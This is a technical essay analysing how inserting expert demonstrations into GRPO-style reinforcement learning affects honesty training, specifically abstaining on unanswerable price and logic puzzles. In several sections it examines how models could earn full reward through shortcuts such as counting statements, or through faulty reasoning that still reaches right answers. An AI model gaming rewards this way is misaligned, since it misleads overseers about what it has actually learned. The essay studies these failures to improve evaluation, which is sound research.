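Liu and colleagues add that if the demonstration is the only member of its group, the update "reduces exactly to the SFT gradient", apart from clipping. This is wrong for the standardised advantage they use. A single reward equals its group's mean and has zero standard deviation, so its advantage is 0/0. Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, say the usual convention is to set this to zero, which means the demonstration has no effect. Recovering supervised fine-tuning would require setting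 the advantage to 1 by hand. The error doesn't affect Liu and colleagues' experiments, which used groups of six.

Suppose rewards are 1 and 0 and only the demonstration succeeds in a group of $G$ responses. Its advantage is then $\sqrt{G-1}$, and its weight relative to fine-tuning is $\sqrt{G-1}/G$ when the ratio is 1. This weight is 0.33 for a group of eight, 0.37 for six and 0.5 for two, which is the maximum. The failures receive the same total weight in the opposite direction. Shrinking the group therefore leads to a comparison between one demonstration and one failure, not to pure imitation.

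### Eight trajectories, one of them inserted

For example, a group might contain seven rollouts and one demonstration, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If $s$ of the eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{(8-s)/s}$ and each wrong one has an advantage of $-\sqrt{s/(8-s)}$.

| Question | The model's seven rollouts | Demonstration's advantage | Rollouts' advantages |
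|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | All "Unknown" | +2.65 | −0.38 each |
| Answerable | Six right, one "Unknown" | +0.38 | +0.38 for each right answer, −2.65 for "Unknown" |
| Answerable | All right | 0 | 0 |
| Unanswerable | All "Unknown" | 0 | 0 |
| Unanswerable | All guess a price | +2.65 | −0.38 each |

If a policy is stuck replying "Unknown" to everything, all eight answers are right on the unanswerable puzzles, which make up half of the price dataset. The demonstration then has no weight, so demonstrations ending in "Unknown" don't reinforce the habit. On the answerable half, the update makes a worked solution more likely and the model's own "Unknown" less likely. Supervised fine-tuning would have made both kinds of demonstration more likely.

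If the policy overshoots and starts guessing prices for the cut puzzles, the abstention demonstrations gain weight again. This is an advantage of the mixed update over fine-tuning, because the model imitates abstention where it is currently guessing, and the same update makes the guesses less likely.

Imitation fades separately for each question as the model learns to solve it. When six of the seven rollouts succeed, the demonstration's advantage is a seventh of what it was when none did, and each successful rollout gets as much credit as the demonstration. On a question the model never solves, the update keeps pushing it strongly towards the demonstration until the end of training.

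The demonstrations' pull fades when the model's final answers are right, even if its reasoning is wrong. Suppose every answerable puzzle in the training data has more statements than every unanswerable one. A model could trace the chain to find the price when the count is high and reply "Unknown" when it is low. Every answer would be right, so every advantage would be zero. The demonstrations would still show the proper search for a missing link, but the model wouldn't learn it from them because they would have no weight in the update. They would regain weight on any puzzles where the statement count was misleading.

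With ANCHOR's groups of six, the extremes are +2.24 and −0.45. ANCHOR's rewards also include a length term, which can create a spread even when every answer is right, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies that spread. If five rollouts earn 1.00 and the demonstration earns 0.99 because it is slightly too long, the demonstration's advantage is −2.24, and the update pushes the policy away from it. This could well happen, because ANCHOR's demonstrations explore every branch they can reach before they settle the question. Proposition 1 assumes a positive advantage, so it doesn't cover such a group. Clipping also works differently when the advantage is negative. The push stops once a token has become 20% less likely, but a rise in the token's probability doesn't stop it.

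LUFFY avoids the magnification because it doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In the first row of the table, its advantages would be +0.875 and −0.125, and a difference of 0.01 in reward would remain a small difference in advantage.

### LUFFY's ratio and the tokens it favours

In principle, LUFFY's importance ratio divides the policy's probability for each token by that of the expert, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* sets the expert's probability to 1, so the ratio is $\pi$, the policy's own probability for the token. This saves computation, allows the use of ready-made datasets, and avoids mismatches where the two models may split text into different tokens. LUFFY also drops clipping for the expert's tokens. With right-or-wrong rewards, this has no effect because the ratio never exceeds 1 and so can't reach the upper clipping limit.

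The new denominator changes what the model learns from. A language model gives each possible token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The gradient of $\log\pi$ with respect to the token's own logit is $1-\pi$. In ANCHOR, with a ratio of 1, the push on a demonstrated token is therefore proportional to $1-\pi$, so unfamiliar tokens get the most. In LUFFY's basic version, the ratio contributes another factor of $\pi$, and the push is at most

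$$\pi(1-\pi)\,|A^\star|.$$

The update on a demonstration token is close to zero when the model finds the token very unlikely or already predicts it confidently, and it is largest when the model gives the token a probability of 50%. The update therefore tends to reinforce the parts of the expert's solution that the model might have written anyway. The demonstration's advantage is largest when the model fails, but that is also when the demonstration is most likely to contain steps that the model finds improbable, and the ratio shrinks the update on those steps.

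In LUFFY's experiments, the basic version improved quickly, then levelled off and finished close to reinforcement learning without demonstrations. Its entropy, which measures how widely the policy spreads probability over possible next tokens, fell much faster than it did without demonstrations. A policy with very low entropy writes nearly the same answer every time, so there is little to compare between its rollouts.

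To remedy this, LUFFY replaces the ratio $x$ with a shaping function, $f(x)=x/(x+0.1)$, which multiplies the gradient by $f'(\pi)=0.1/(\pi+0.1)^2$. The next table gives the push on a token's logit before multiplying by the advantage and the averaging factors, which differ between the methods.

| Token's probability | ANCHOR, ratio 1 | LUFFY without shaping | LUFFY with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
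| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 1% | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| 10% | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.225 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.069 |
| 90% | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.009 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

With shaping, LUFFY favours steps that are unlikely but plausible under the model, because the push on a token peaks at a probability of about 8% instead of 50%. A token at 0.1% gets ten times the push it would get without shaping, but still only about a hundredth of what ANCHOR would give it.

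With shaping, entropy stayed higher than in ordinary reinforcement learning, where it fell to nearly zero after about 200 steps. Early in training, the model's answers grew closer in length to the expert's, and its reward dipped. Later, its own rollouts became more prominent and its reward overtook that of the ordinary method. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* reads this as a move from imitation to exploration, which fits the arithmetic of the advantages. The change in length shows that the model copied something from the expert, but it is a weak indicator because a model can copy length without copying the reasoning.

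### Which parts of an abstention demonstration get the push

Neither formula distinguishes reasoning from formatting, because both depend on the probability the model already assigns to each token. The following inference from the formulas uses invented probabilities, not measurements.

For the price puzzle without the egg statement, a demonstration in ANCHOR's format would record that a burger costs $14, work out that a pie costs $10, find that no further price follows, and conclude that the BLT's price can't be determined. Tags mark each step and the final answer. The prompt spells out these tags, so the model soon predicts them with near certainty. The answer "Unknown" is also likely once it follows a sentence concluding that the price can't be determined. The improbable token comes earlier, where the demonstration stops deriving prices and a guessing model would invent one for the eggs.

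Suppose the model gives the token that begins the verdict a probability of 2%, the closing "Unknown" 90% and a tag 99%.

- In LUFFY without shaping, the pushes are 0.020, 0.090 and 0.010. The update strengthens the closing word more than four times as much as the step that justifies it.
- With shaping, they are 0.136, 0.009 and 0.001, so the justifying step gets about 15 times as much as the closing word.
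- In ANCHOR they are 0.98, 0.10 and 0.01.

By this reasoning, LUFFY's basic version carries the greatest risk of teaching imitated abstention, and ANCHOR and LUFFY's shaped version place their emphasis better. But a token can also be improbable for incidental reasons. ANCHOR's program visits dead ends first and leaves the path to the answer for last, an order the model has no reason to choose. The program's choices of which dish to price next may therefore be as improbable as its decision to stop. Emphasizing rare tokens would then teach the model the program's search order as well as when to stop.

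The update makes "Unknown" more likely after a correct search, which is harmless in itself. But because the model uses the same parameters everywhere, the update may also make "Unknown" more likely after a careless search. Rollouts that wrongly abstain on answerable puzzles would then receive negative advantages, which would counteract this effect, but a careless "Unknown" on an unanswerable puzzle earns full reward.

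### What exact correction would do

An inserted demonstration makes the update biased. On average, the update no longer points in the direction that most increases the expected reward of the model's own answers. Exact importance weights can remove this bias in some settings. Zhan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ExGRPO*, prove this for a method that replays a model's own earlier successes. Each group contains one old answer and several new ones. If the old answer's contribution is multiplied by

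$$W=\prod_t \frac{\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{past}}(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})},$$

its expected value equals that of a fresh answer from the current policy. Here $q$ is the question, $o$ the old answer and $\pi_{\text{past}}$ the policy that wrote it. The proof works even though the advantage depends on the rest of the group, because it holds the other answers fixed while averaging over the replayed one.

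The proof holds only if the past policy can write any answer that the current policy might write. (The paper states this condition the other way round, but language models that sample from their full distribution satisfy both versions.) Demonstrations from a program that writes one fixed solution per puzzle don't meet this condition, because the program never writes any other solution, and changing the weight on the one it does write can't make up for the missing ones.

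The weight would also be tiny. The program's probability for its own solution is 1, so $W$ equals the policy's probability of writing the entire text. For 300 tokens at 80% each, that is about $10^{-29}$. Exact weighting would leave the demonstration with practically no influence, so it is largely the bias that lets the model learn from a text it would almost never have produced.

Even for replayed answers, the exact weight is impractical because it multiplies the ratios of all the tokens. If the current policy gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% higher than the past policy did, the weight is about 21,000, and one answer dominates the batch. Zhan and colleagues therefore apply LUFFY's shaping function to the ratios of individual tokens, which adds a small bias but reduces variance. LUFFY's theoretical guarantee assumes that the weights stay between two positive bounds, but the practical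 version has no lower bound. Even under that assumption, the guarantee shows only that training approaches a point where the gradient vanishes, which needn't be a good policy.

### Evidence that the bias can do damage

Agrawal and colleagues study a related method in which the model writes every answer itself, but with the opening part of a reference solution in its prompt as a hint. The aim is to train the model to solve the problem without the hint. Both probabilities in the ratio come from the same model, one without the hint and one with it, so the correction is easy to compute.

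Suppose the model succeeds with probability $p$ without the hint and $q$ with it. Agrawal and colleagues prove that exact correction multiplies the average credit for a success by $p/q$ and the average penalty for a failure by $(1-p)/(1-q)$. If the hint raises success from 1% to 50%, successes keep 2% of their credit on average and failures count almost double. Successes that the model could nearly have reached alone keep most of their credit, but those that merely repeat the hint keep little because, as with the program's solution, the model wouldn't have written that text itself.

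When they left out the ratio and scored the hinted answers as if the model had written them without a hint, the gradient spiked early and the reward later collapsed. ANCHOR treats its demonstration in much the same way, yet Liu and colleagues found that its gradients on the logic puzzles shrank quickly and smoothly. This may be because every answer in a hinted group comes from the wrong distribution, including failures that the update makes less likely, whereas in ANCHOR's groups only the demonstration does, and it is usually a success that the update makes more likely. Neither paper tests this explanation.

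Other methods treat the hinted prompt as a separate task, on the assumption that the skill will carry over. These didn't collapse. Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 595 problems that it had failed 64 times each, then averaged its accuracy over three mathematics tests. Plain GRPO reached 27.8%, the best of these hinted methods 30.3% and the corrected method 31.7%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, one hinted method fell to 16.4%, below plain GRPO at 17.6%, while the corrected method reached 19.4%. Each small-model result comes from a single run. The correction appears to help, but optimising a somewhat wrong objective was often better than having no successes to learn from.

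In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) train a model to write stories by inserting a complete human story beside five of the model's own. A language model grades the stories. They describe their update as biased, and they limit the bias rather than remove it. They leave the human story out of the group's mean and standard deviation, so it can't lower the advantages of the other five. They also multiply the human story's own advantage by a factor that rises from 0 to 0.4 over the first 15 steps.

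This suits graded stories, whose scores nearly always differ, but it wouldn't transfer directly to price puzzles. If all five rollouts received a reward of 0, their standard deviation would also be 0, and the method would divide a successful demonstration's reward of 1 by only the small constant it adds, $10^{-6}$. The demonstration's advantage would be 400,000 even after being multiplied by 0.4. Including the demonstration in the statistics, as ANCHOR does, prevents such an extreme value.

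### Learning from data that someone else wrote

The usual derivation of GRPO starts from the policy's own samples, which makes a demonstration look like an intruder. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, derive a simplified version of the update without assuming who wrote the answers. They ask for a policy that earns more reward without moving too far from the current one, $\pi_{\text{now}}$. In the best such policy $\pi$, the quantity

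$$r(y)-\tau\big(\log\pi(y)-\log\pi_{\text{now}}(y)\big)$$

is the same for every answer $y$, where $r$ is the reward and $\tau$ sets the price of moving. An answer that earns more must have become correspondingly more likely. They then take the squared differences of this quantity between pairs of answers as a loss. One gradient step on that loss changes the parameters in proportion to

$$\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i),$$

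where $\bar r$ is the group's mean reward. At a ratio of 1, ANCHOR's update has this form, apart from its division by the standard deviation and by each answer's length. A demonstration is therefore a legitimate member of the group, and the missing correction isn't automatically a mistake.

The derivation alone doesn't guarantee a good result. The data must also be reasonably balanced and cover the important answers. Yao and colleagues show with a three-choice example that a fixed, lopsided dataset can lead to an inferior policy. The same can happen with abstention. Suppose 5% of the data are right answers, which earn 1, 60% are abstentions, which earn 0, and 35% are wrong answers, which earn −1. The mean reward is −0.30. If the policy has one logit for each choice, the update pushes it towards the right answer by 0.065, towards abstention by 0.18 and away from the wrong answer by 0.245.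 If the data never change, the policy ends up always abstaining because the data contain so many abstentions, even though right answers earn more. Fresh rollouts and inserted solutions both change these proportions.

Yao and colleagues also find that clipping contributes far more to GRPO's stability than importance weights do, and that the clipping range can often be much wider than usual. This seems to conflict with the collapse Agrawal and colleagues observed. Both findings could hold if importance weights matter little when the data stay close to the policy or cover the alternatives well, but matter a great deal when a hint makes every answer in the group unrepresentative. This explanation is a guess until someone varies both the weights and the data in one experiment.

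### Bias and superficial learning

Bias concerns which objective the update pursues, not whether the model learns grounded or imitated abstention, but the two can be connected. Agrawal and colleagues give a small example in which a shortcut always works with a hint and never without one, while a sound method sometimes works in both cases. Training on the hinted task favours the shortcut, so the wrong objective produces superficial learning here, while training on the real task, without the hint, favours the sound method.

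But an unbiased update can produce it as well. A model that counts statements and is always right on its training puzzles already earns the highest reward, so an exact gradient would not change it. Zhan and colleagues noticed something similar when they replayed answers. Some of the model's own answers had reached the right result through faulty reasoning and so earned the final-answer reward. Repeated replay spread the fault, and models wrote invalid blocks of code in their solutions to mathematics problems.

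A demonstration can help because it makes particular steps more likely. On a price puzzle with missing information, for example, the model becomes more likely to work through the prices and stop where it can't work out the next one. Whether it learns those steps or only their wording depends on the training data and on how long the demonstrations keep their weight in the update.

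## The direct experiment on deductive puzzles

The ANCHOR experiment is the closest there is to a direct test of whether inserted demonstrations teach grounded abstention. In a paper now titled *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning for Honesty Alignment in Language Models on Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on puzzles, some of which can't be answered from the information in the prompt. With ANCHOR, one of the three models learned to respond correctly to almost every price puzzle, answerable or not. But the same model did nearly as well with GRPO and no demonstrations, once it had practised on easier puzzles. The price puzzles also appear to contain a cue that would let a model abstain correctly without checking whether a link in the deduction is missing.

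### How the puzzles work

The price puzzles, called GraphLA, follow Ouyang's design but are larger. A program picks 15 dishes and gives each a price between $10 and $50. One statement gives the price of one dish directly, and every other statement links the prices of two dishes. A single path of 5 to 14 statements leads to the dish whose price the model has to find. The remaining statements branch off this path and aren't needed to find the price.

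In one printed example, a crab cake costs $17, and two crab cakes cost $286 less than eight bowls of ramen at another restaurant, so each bowl costs $40. Eight more steps give the price of the dish the puzzle asks about, which is $10. Five of the 15 statements are irrelevant.

Deleting one statement from the path makes a puzzle unanswerable.

The logic puzzles, called GraphLI, are about students and campus events. The program chains together standard rules of inference, such as "if A then B; A; therefore B", to a depth of 15 steps and adds five irrelevant rules. The task is to decide whether a given conclusion follows. The program makes unanswerable versions by removing a premise, altering a premise, or altering the conclusion. In one printed example, the rules imply that if Clara celebrated a friend's birthday, then Tina voted in the student elections and David prepared his slides. The question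 replaces Tina's vote with Xander's lunch. The only rule connecting these two events lets one infer the vote from the lunch, not the lunch from the vote, so the conclusion doesn't follow and the correct reply is "No".

The program that writes the demonstrations puts the path to the answer last, so a model that copies it can't stop after a lucky guess. To choose that order, the program must find the path before it starts writing. The learner sees the same statements but hasn't found the path when it starts writing, so a small imitation gap remains in the order of the steps, though not in the verdict.

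Liu and colleagues use synthetic puzzles mainly because a puzzle's structure fully determines whether it has an answer, and because they can set the difficulty exactly. Realistic questions mix reasoning with factual knowledge and style, which makes it hard to tell why a model failed. Similar questions may also have appeared in the model's original training data.

The three models are Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, Qwen-3-0.6B and Qwen-3-1.7B, where the last number is the size in billions of parameters. Before training, their accuracy on answerable price puzzles with 5 to 13 dishes fell almost to zero once the path was longer than six steps. On the logic puzzles, their accuracy approached the level of random guessing at about eight steps. The puzzles used for training were harder than these.

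### Results on the price puzzles

GraphLA has 5,346 puzzles for training, 594 for validation and 594 for testing, and half the puzzles in each set are unanswerable. Plain GRPO used the same five rollouts per puzzle as ANCHOR but without the demonstration. The easy-to-hard curriculum used ordinary GRPO, first on puzzles with five dishes and then on the full-size ones. Liu and colleagues tried three learning rates each for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

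The table gives accuracy in percent, with unanswerable puzzles first and answerable ones second.

| Training | Qwen-2.5-3B | Qwen-3-0.6B | Qwen-3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 / 0.7 | 16.8 / 0.0 | 0.7 / 0.7 |
| SFT | 99.7 / 7.7 | 31.6 / 4.0 | 99.7 / 33.3 |
| GRPO | 100 / 0.0 | 100 / 0.0 | 100 / 0.0 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 98.0 / 4.7 | 100 / 5.1 | 99.7 / 23.2 |
| Easy-to-hard GRPO | 89.2 / 99.0 | 100 / 0.0 | 99.3 / 94.9 |
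| ANCHOR | 91.9 / 39.4 | 98.3 / 22.9 | 99.3 / 99.3 |
| ANCHOR, easy-to-hard | 99.7 / 97.6 | 96.6 / 29.3 | 99.7 / 98.7 |

After plain GRPO, all three models scored the same as a model that always replies "Unknown". Their accuracy before training helps explain why. Qwen-2.5-3B was right on 18.9% of the unanswerable puzzles and 0.7% of the answerable ones. If all puzzles of a kind were equally hard for it, about 65% of its groups of five responses to unanswerable puzzles would contain a correct one, compared with 3.5% for answerable puzzles. Almost all of the early training signal would therefore favour "Unknown". Qwen-3-1.7B started at 0.7% on both kinds and ended with the same scores as the others, perhaps because "Unknown" is right for half of the training set, while any particular price is right for only a few puzzles.

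Liu and colleagues say that models trained with SFT also behaved much like a model that always gives the more common answer. This fits Qwen-2.5-3B fairly well, but Qwen-3-1.7B solved a third of the answerable puzzles after SFT, and Qwen-3-0.6B got most puzzles of both kinds wrong.

Adding GRPO after SFT lowered Qwen-3-1.7B's accuracy on answerable puzzles from 33.3% to 23.2%. The usual explanation for GRPO's failures, vanishing advantages, doesn't obviously apply to a model that already solves a third of the puzzles. It could still apply if the model always solved the short puzzles and never the long ones, because few groups would then contain both successes and failures. Accuracy by path length would show whether the model did this, but the published scores don't include it.

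The best evidence in the paper for mixing demonstrations into reinforcement learning is the comparison between ANCHOR and SFT followed by GRPO. Both methods use the same demonstrations and reward the model's own answers, but Qwen-3-1.7B solved 99.3% of the answerable puzzles with ANCHOR and 23.2% with SFT followed by GRPO. The gap is far too large to be explained by which puzzles were in the test set. It could still depend partly on the particular training runs, since the results include only one figure per method and no spread across repeated runs.

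### Wrong prices and false "Unknowns"

The test set has 297 answerable puzzles and 297 unanswerable ones. With ANCHOR, Qwen-3-1.7B got 295 of each right. This result can't come from blanket abstention, because a model that always abstained would have scored zero on the answerable puzzles. The model must have worked out 295 prices, many of them through long chains of arithmetic, and it wrongly abstained at most twice.

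The other two ANCHOR results are harder to interpret. Qwen-2.5-3B failed on 180 of the 297 answerable puzzles, but the scores don't show whether it replied "Unknown", calculated a wrong price, or broke the required format. Its over-abstention rate on answerable puzzles could be anywhere from zero, if every failure was a wrong price and the model was just bad at long calculations, to a severe 61%, if every failure was an "Unknown". For Qwen-3-0.6B, which failed on 229 puzzles, the upper limit is 77%.

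Even in the worst case these limits allow, Qwen-2.5-3B abstained on 92% of unanswerable puzzles and 61% of answerable ones, and Qwen-3-0.6B on 98% and 77%. So both models distinguished the two kinds somewhat. They could have traced the path and abstained because they failed to find a price. Or they could have recognised unanswerable puzzles by some other feature and then made mistakes in the arithmetic. Counting the false "Unknowns" separately from the wrong prices would help a lot in distinguishing these explanations, and it would need no new training.

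It's also unclear which demonstrations mattered. Models trained with plain GRPO already abstained on every unanswerable puzzle without seeing any examples of abstention, and the prompt includes an instruction to write "Unknown" if the price can't be determined. The models lacked the ability to find a price when there was one. So on the price puzzles, the demonstrations seem mainly to have taught the models when *not* to abstain. This fits the update rule, which gives an abstention demonstration almost no weight while the model already replies "Unknown". A follow-up could test this by inserting demonstrations only for the answerable puzzles. If the results stayed the same, the abstention examples would have contributed little.

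### Success without demonstrations

The easy-to-hard curriculum reached an overall accuracy of 94.1% with Qwen-2.5-3B, compared with 65.7% for ANCHOR alone. With Qwen-3-1.7B it reached 97.1%, just below ANCHOR's 99.3%. It failed with Qwen-3-0.6B, which went back to the scores of a model that always replies "Unknown". ANCHOR reached 60.6% with Qwen-3-0.6B.

The curriculum did better than ANCHOR alone on the logic puzzles with all three models. The next table gives overall accuracy in percent, followed in brackets by accuracy on the 145 unanswerable test puzzles and on the 155 answerable ones.

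| Training | Qwen-2.5-3B | Qwen-3-0.6B | Qwen-3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 53.7 (46.2 / 60.6) | 50.3 (53.8 / 47.1) | 48.7 (50.3 / 47.1) |
| GRPO | 50.3 (38.6 / 61.3) | 61.0 (49.7 / 71.6) | 78.3 (84.1 / 72.9) |
| SFT, then GRPO | 51.7 (0.0 / 100) | 58.0 (60.0 / 56.1) | 64.3 (62.8 / 65.8) |
| Easy-to-hard GRPO | 89.0 (82.8 / 94.8) | 87.0 (85.5 / 88.4) | 90.7 (99.3 / 82.6) |
| ANCHOR | 78.3 (79.3 / 77.4) | 83.0 (79.3 / 86.5) | 86.0 (73.1 / 98.1) |
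| ANCHOR, easy-to-hard | 81.7 (62.8 / 99.4) | 94.0 (92.4 / 95.5) | 92.3 (91.7 / 92.9) |

The test set has only 300 puzzles, so the curriculum's lead of 4 to 5 points with the two Qwen-3 models could be due to chance, though its lead of nearly 11 points with Qwen-2.5-3B is unlikely to be.

The two kinds of error also matter differently for honesty. Qwen-3-1.7B failed to reject 39 of the 145 conclusions that didn't follow when trained with ANCHOR, compared with 23 with plain GRPO and one with curriculum training. So ANCHOR raised this model's overall accuracy but made it less likely to recognise an unsupported conclusion. Qwen-2.5-3B after SFT and GRPO is a more extreme case, since its scores match those of a model that always replies "Yes".

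Liu and colleagues argue that the curriculum is fragile, and they have some evidence. When the easy stage used puzzles with eight dishes instead of five, Qwen-2.5-3B learned nothing in either stage, while Qwen-3-1.7B learned faster than it did with five. The easy puzzles therefore have to suit the model. Liu and colleagues also report that combining the curriculum with ANCHOR performs best in nearly all settings, but it came first in only four of the six combinations of model and puzzle. With Qwen-2.5-3B on the logic puzzles, adding ANCHOR to the curriculum lowered accuracy from 89.0% to 81.7%.

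An independent experiment also found that easier examples can replace demonstrations. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to find a route through a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten nodes each. At first, the model never found the right route. They chose not to use demonstrations and tried three more elaborate methods, including two that give credit for individual steps, but all three failed. Rewarding individual steps also failed on Liu and colleagues' puzzles.

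Mixing in an equal number of networks with five branches of five nodes worked, but the choice of easy examples mattered here too. With two-branch networks in the mix, the model often explored only two branches before answering. With branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly and showed no sign of backtracking on harder networks. In both cases it got full reward on the easy half and none on the hard half. When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed all the difficulty levels, the model also learned the hard task.

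The model learned these shortcuts from reward alone, so removing expert demonstrations doesn't guarantee that a model learns the intended method. But the networks always had a route, so the experiment didn't test abstention.

The two experiments show that demonstrations aren't necessary for learning such tasks if easier versions exist and the model can solve some of them. Demonstrations are more useful when the model can't solve even the easy versions, which is probably what happened to Qwen-3-0.6B on the price puzzles. The curriculum's success also weakens the case that ANCHOR's models abstain correctly *because* an expert showed them how. They may only have needed some way to start earning reward on answerable puzzles, which easier puzzles also provided.

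### Fourteen statements or fifteen

Both printed price puzzles mention 15 dishes, but the answerable one has 15 statements and the unanswerable one has 14. This difference probably comes from how the puzzles are generated. Ouyang's published algorithm makes a puzzle unanswerable by deleting one statement without replacing it, and Liu and colleagues describe the same deletion with the number of dishes fixed at 15. If their generator does nothing else, every answerable puzzle in GraphLA has 15 statements and every unanswerable one has 14. A model could then always decide correctly whether to abstain by counting the statements.

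The unanswerable example also gives no dish's price outright. All 14 statements link two dishes, and together they connect all 15 dishes to one another, so the deleted statement must have been the one that gave the starting price. A model could spot this without tracing anything. But this second cue covers only some of the puzzles, because the program can delete any statement on the path except the one that mentions the dish in question. With deletions spread evenly over the path lengths and positions that the paper lists, 10 of 85 combinations, or about one in eight, remove the starting price. (At 60 puzzles per combination there would be 5,100 unanswerable puzzles, but GraphLA has 3,267, so the actual share may differ.)

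Language models have learned this kind of shortcut before. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether a conclusion followed from a list of facts and rules. A conclusion is more likely to follow when there are more rules, and in one of their datasets it followed in 92.7% of the problems with 80 rules. On problems that needed six steps, BERT scored 95.5% on new examples from the generator used in training but 57.3% on examples from a different one.

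They then rebalanced the data so that, for most problems, the number of rules no longer predicted the answer. The original model's six-step accuracy fell to 88.3% on the rebalanced problems. A model trained on the rebalanced data did better on the other generator's problems, at 68.1%. BERT can solve the problems properly. Zhang and colleagues proved this by constructing a set of parameters that does so, but training didn't find it.

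The comparison with ANCHOR has limits. BERT gave its answer without writing any reasoning, whereas the Qwen models write a step for each price. A difference between 14 and 15 statements is also harder to detect than one between 38 and 80, although the smaller difference is a perfect predictor and BERT's cue was only a good one.

Counting could explain why a model abstains on the right puzzles, but not how Qwen-3-1.7B found 295 correct prices. That model can trace a path, so it can probably also notice when the path breaks. It therefore needs the counting shortcut least, although it would look the most suspicious. Counting is a more serious possibility for the two weaker ANCHOR models, which were good at abstaining but bad at finding prices. Models trained with the curriculum could use the same cue, so it doesn't favour either training method.

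Adding an irrelevant dish to each unanswerable puzzle would correct its count to 15 statements, but the puzzle would then mention 16 dishes, so a model could still abstain whenever there were fewer statements than dishes. Removing both cues requires deleting a statement from some answerable puzzles while keeping them answerable. For example, if two irrelevant dishes are linked to each other and one of them is linked to the main path, deleting the link to the main path leaves 15 dishes and 14 statements, as in an unanswerable puzzle, but the price in question can still be found.

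Altering statements instead of deleting them is simpler. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes a generator for logic problems that corrupts a randomly chosen premise from the proof and uses random strings as names, so that neither the position of the change nor familiar words reveal the answer. GraphLI already does some of this, since only one of its three ways to make a puzzle unanswerable removes a statement. Counting is therefore less useful there, and ANCHOR's scores on unanswerable logic puzzles were lower, at 73% to 79%. But the logic puzzles differ from the price puzzles in so many other ways that the lower scores aren't evidence that the model used counting in the price puzzles.

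### What remains untested

All the test puzzles come from the same generator and settings as the training puzzles. The numbers and dishes change, but the sentence patterns and puzzle size stay the same. Liu and colleagues didn't reword the puzzles, pad them, or compare twin questions, so their results can't show whether the abstention is grounded or a habit that fits this generator. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) proposes counting reasoning as a shortcut if the answer is right while a cue is present and wrong once the cue is gone, even if the written steps look plausible. Applying this criterion to the price puzzles would help distinguish the two, and would mean testing the trained models on puzzles with balanced counts.

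They didn't examine the models' internal activity either, but a simpler check would be informative. ANCHOR's prompt asks for one dish and its price in each step, so a program could check whether a model worked out every price it could before writing "Unknown". A model that abstains after two steps when ten prices were available hasn't shown that the path is broken. The published scores cover only the final answers.

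The logic puzzles test abstention less well than the price puzzles because their answers are yes or no. "No" means that the conclusion doesn't follow, so it is an answer rather than a refusal to answer, and guessing is right half the time. On the price puzzles, a model has to choose between "Unknown" and a specific number, which is closer to the choice it faces with an ordinary question.

All three models come from the Qwen family and have at most 3 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues cite the cost of larger models and expect the main trends to hold for other models. I'm not sure they would, because stronger models can have the opposite problem. In Ouyang's tests, OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, solved every answerable puzzle but still gave a price for 18% to 42% of the unanswerable ones, depending on path length. It did worst on the shortest paths, where it tended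 to make unfounded assumptions. Such a model doesn't need to learn how to find prices. If it were trained with ANCHOR, its own rollouts would mostly succeed on answerable puzzles, so the demonstrations that ended in "Unknown" would have the most effect on training.

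## What hybrid training has shown in mathematics

Most claims that mixed-policy training goes beyond imitation come from mathematics, where programs can check answers to thousands of problems. These experiments test whether mixing demonstrations into reinforcement learning beats the simpler approach of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. A few also show whether a model learns a method from its demonstrations or only a style. They don't measure abstention, because every problem has an answer and the usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Much of the lead that mixing appeared to have in 2025 came from faulty SFT baselines.

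### How much the model writes for itself

Yu and colleagues sort these methods by whether they have an explicit SFT loss. For abstention, this distinction matters less than how much of each answer the model has to write.

LUFFY places a complete expert solution in the group. Supervised reinforcement fine-tuning (SRFT), by Fu, Chen and colleagues, adds an SFT loss to the reinforcement-learning loss and adjusts the balance according to the policy's entropy. (An unrelated technique has the same initials.) CHORD, introduced in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025), also adds the two losses, but lowers the weight on SFT as training goes on. ReLIFT alternates between the two kinds of training, while HPT switches between them question by question. Prefix-RFT and PrefixRL give the model the opening of an expert solution and let it finish.

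| Method | What the model learns to copy | What it writes itself |
|---|---|---|
| LUFFY | One complete solution per question | Seven complete solutions to the same question |
| SRFT | Complete solutions | Complete solutions in the same batch |
| CHORD | Complete solutions, with less weight over time | Complete solutions to other questions |
| ReLIFT | Complete solutions to questions it has failed | Complete solutions between the SFT phases |
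| HPT | A complete solution if all its rollouts fail | Complete solutions, which it learns from if any succeeds |
| Prefix-RFT | The opening of a solution | The rest, including the final answer |
| PrefixRL | Nothing, although it reads an opening | The rest, or a complete solution if there is no opening |

All but the last two methods directly raise the probability of the expert's final answer, even if that answer is "Unknown". A prefix method could instead show the model the start of a search for a missing price and let it produce the final answer itself.

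The amount of imitation also changes during training. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* reports that only 2% of HPT's data comes from demonstrations by the end.

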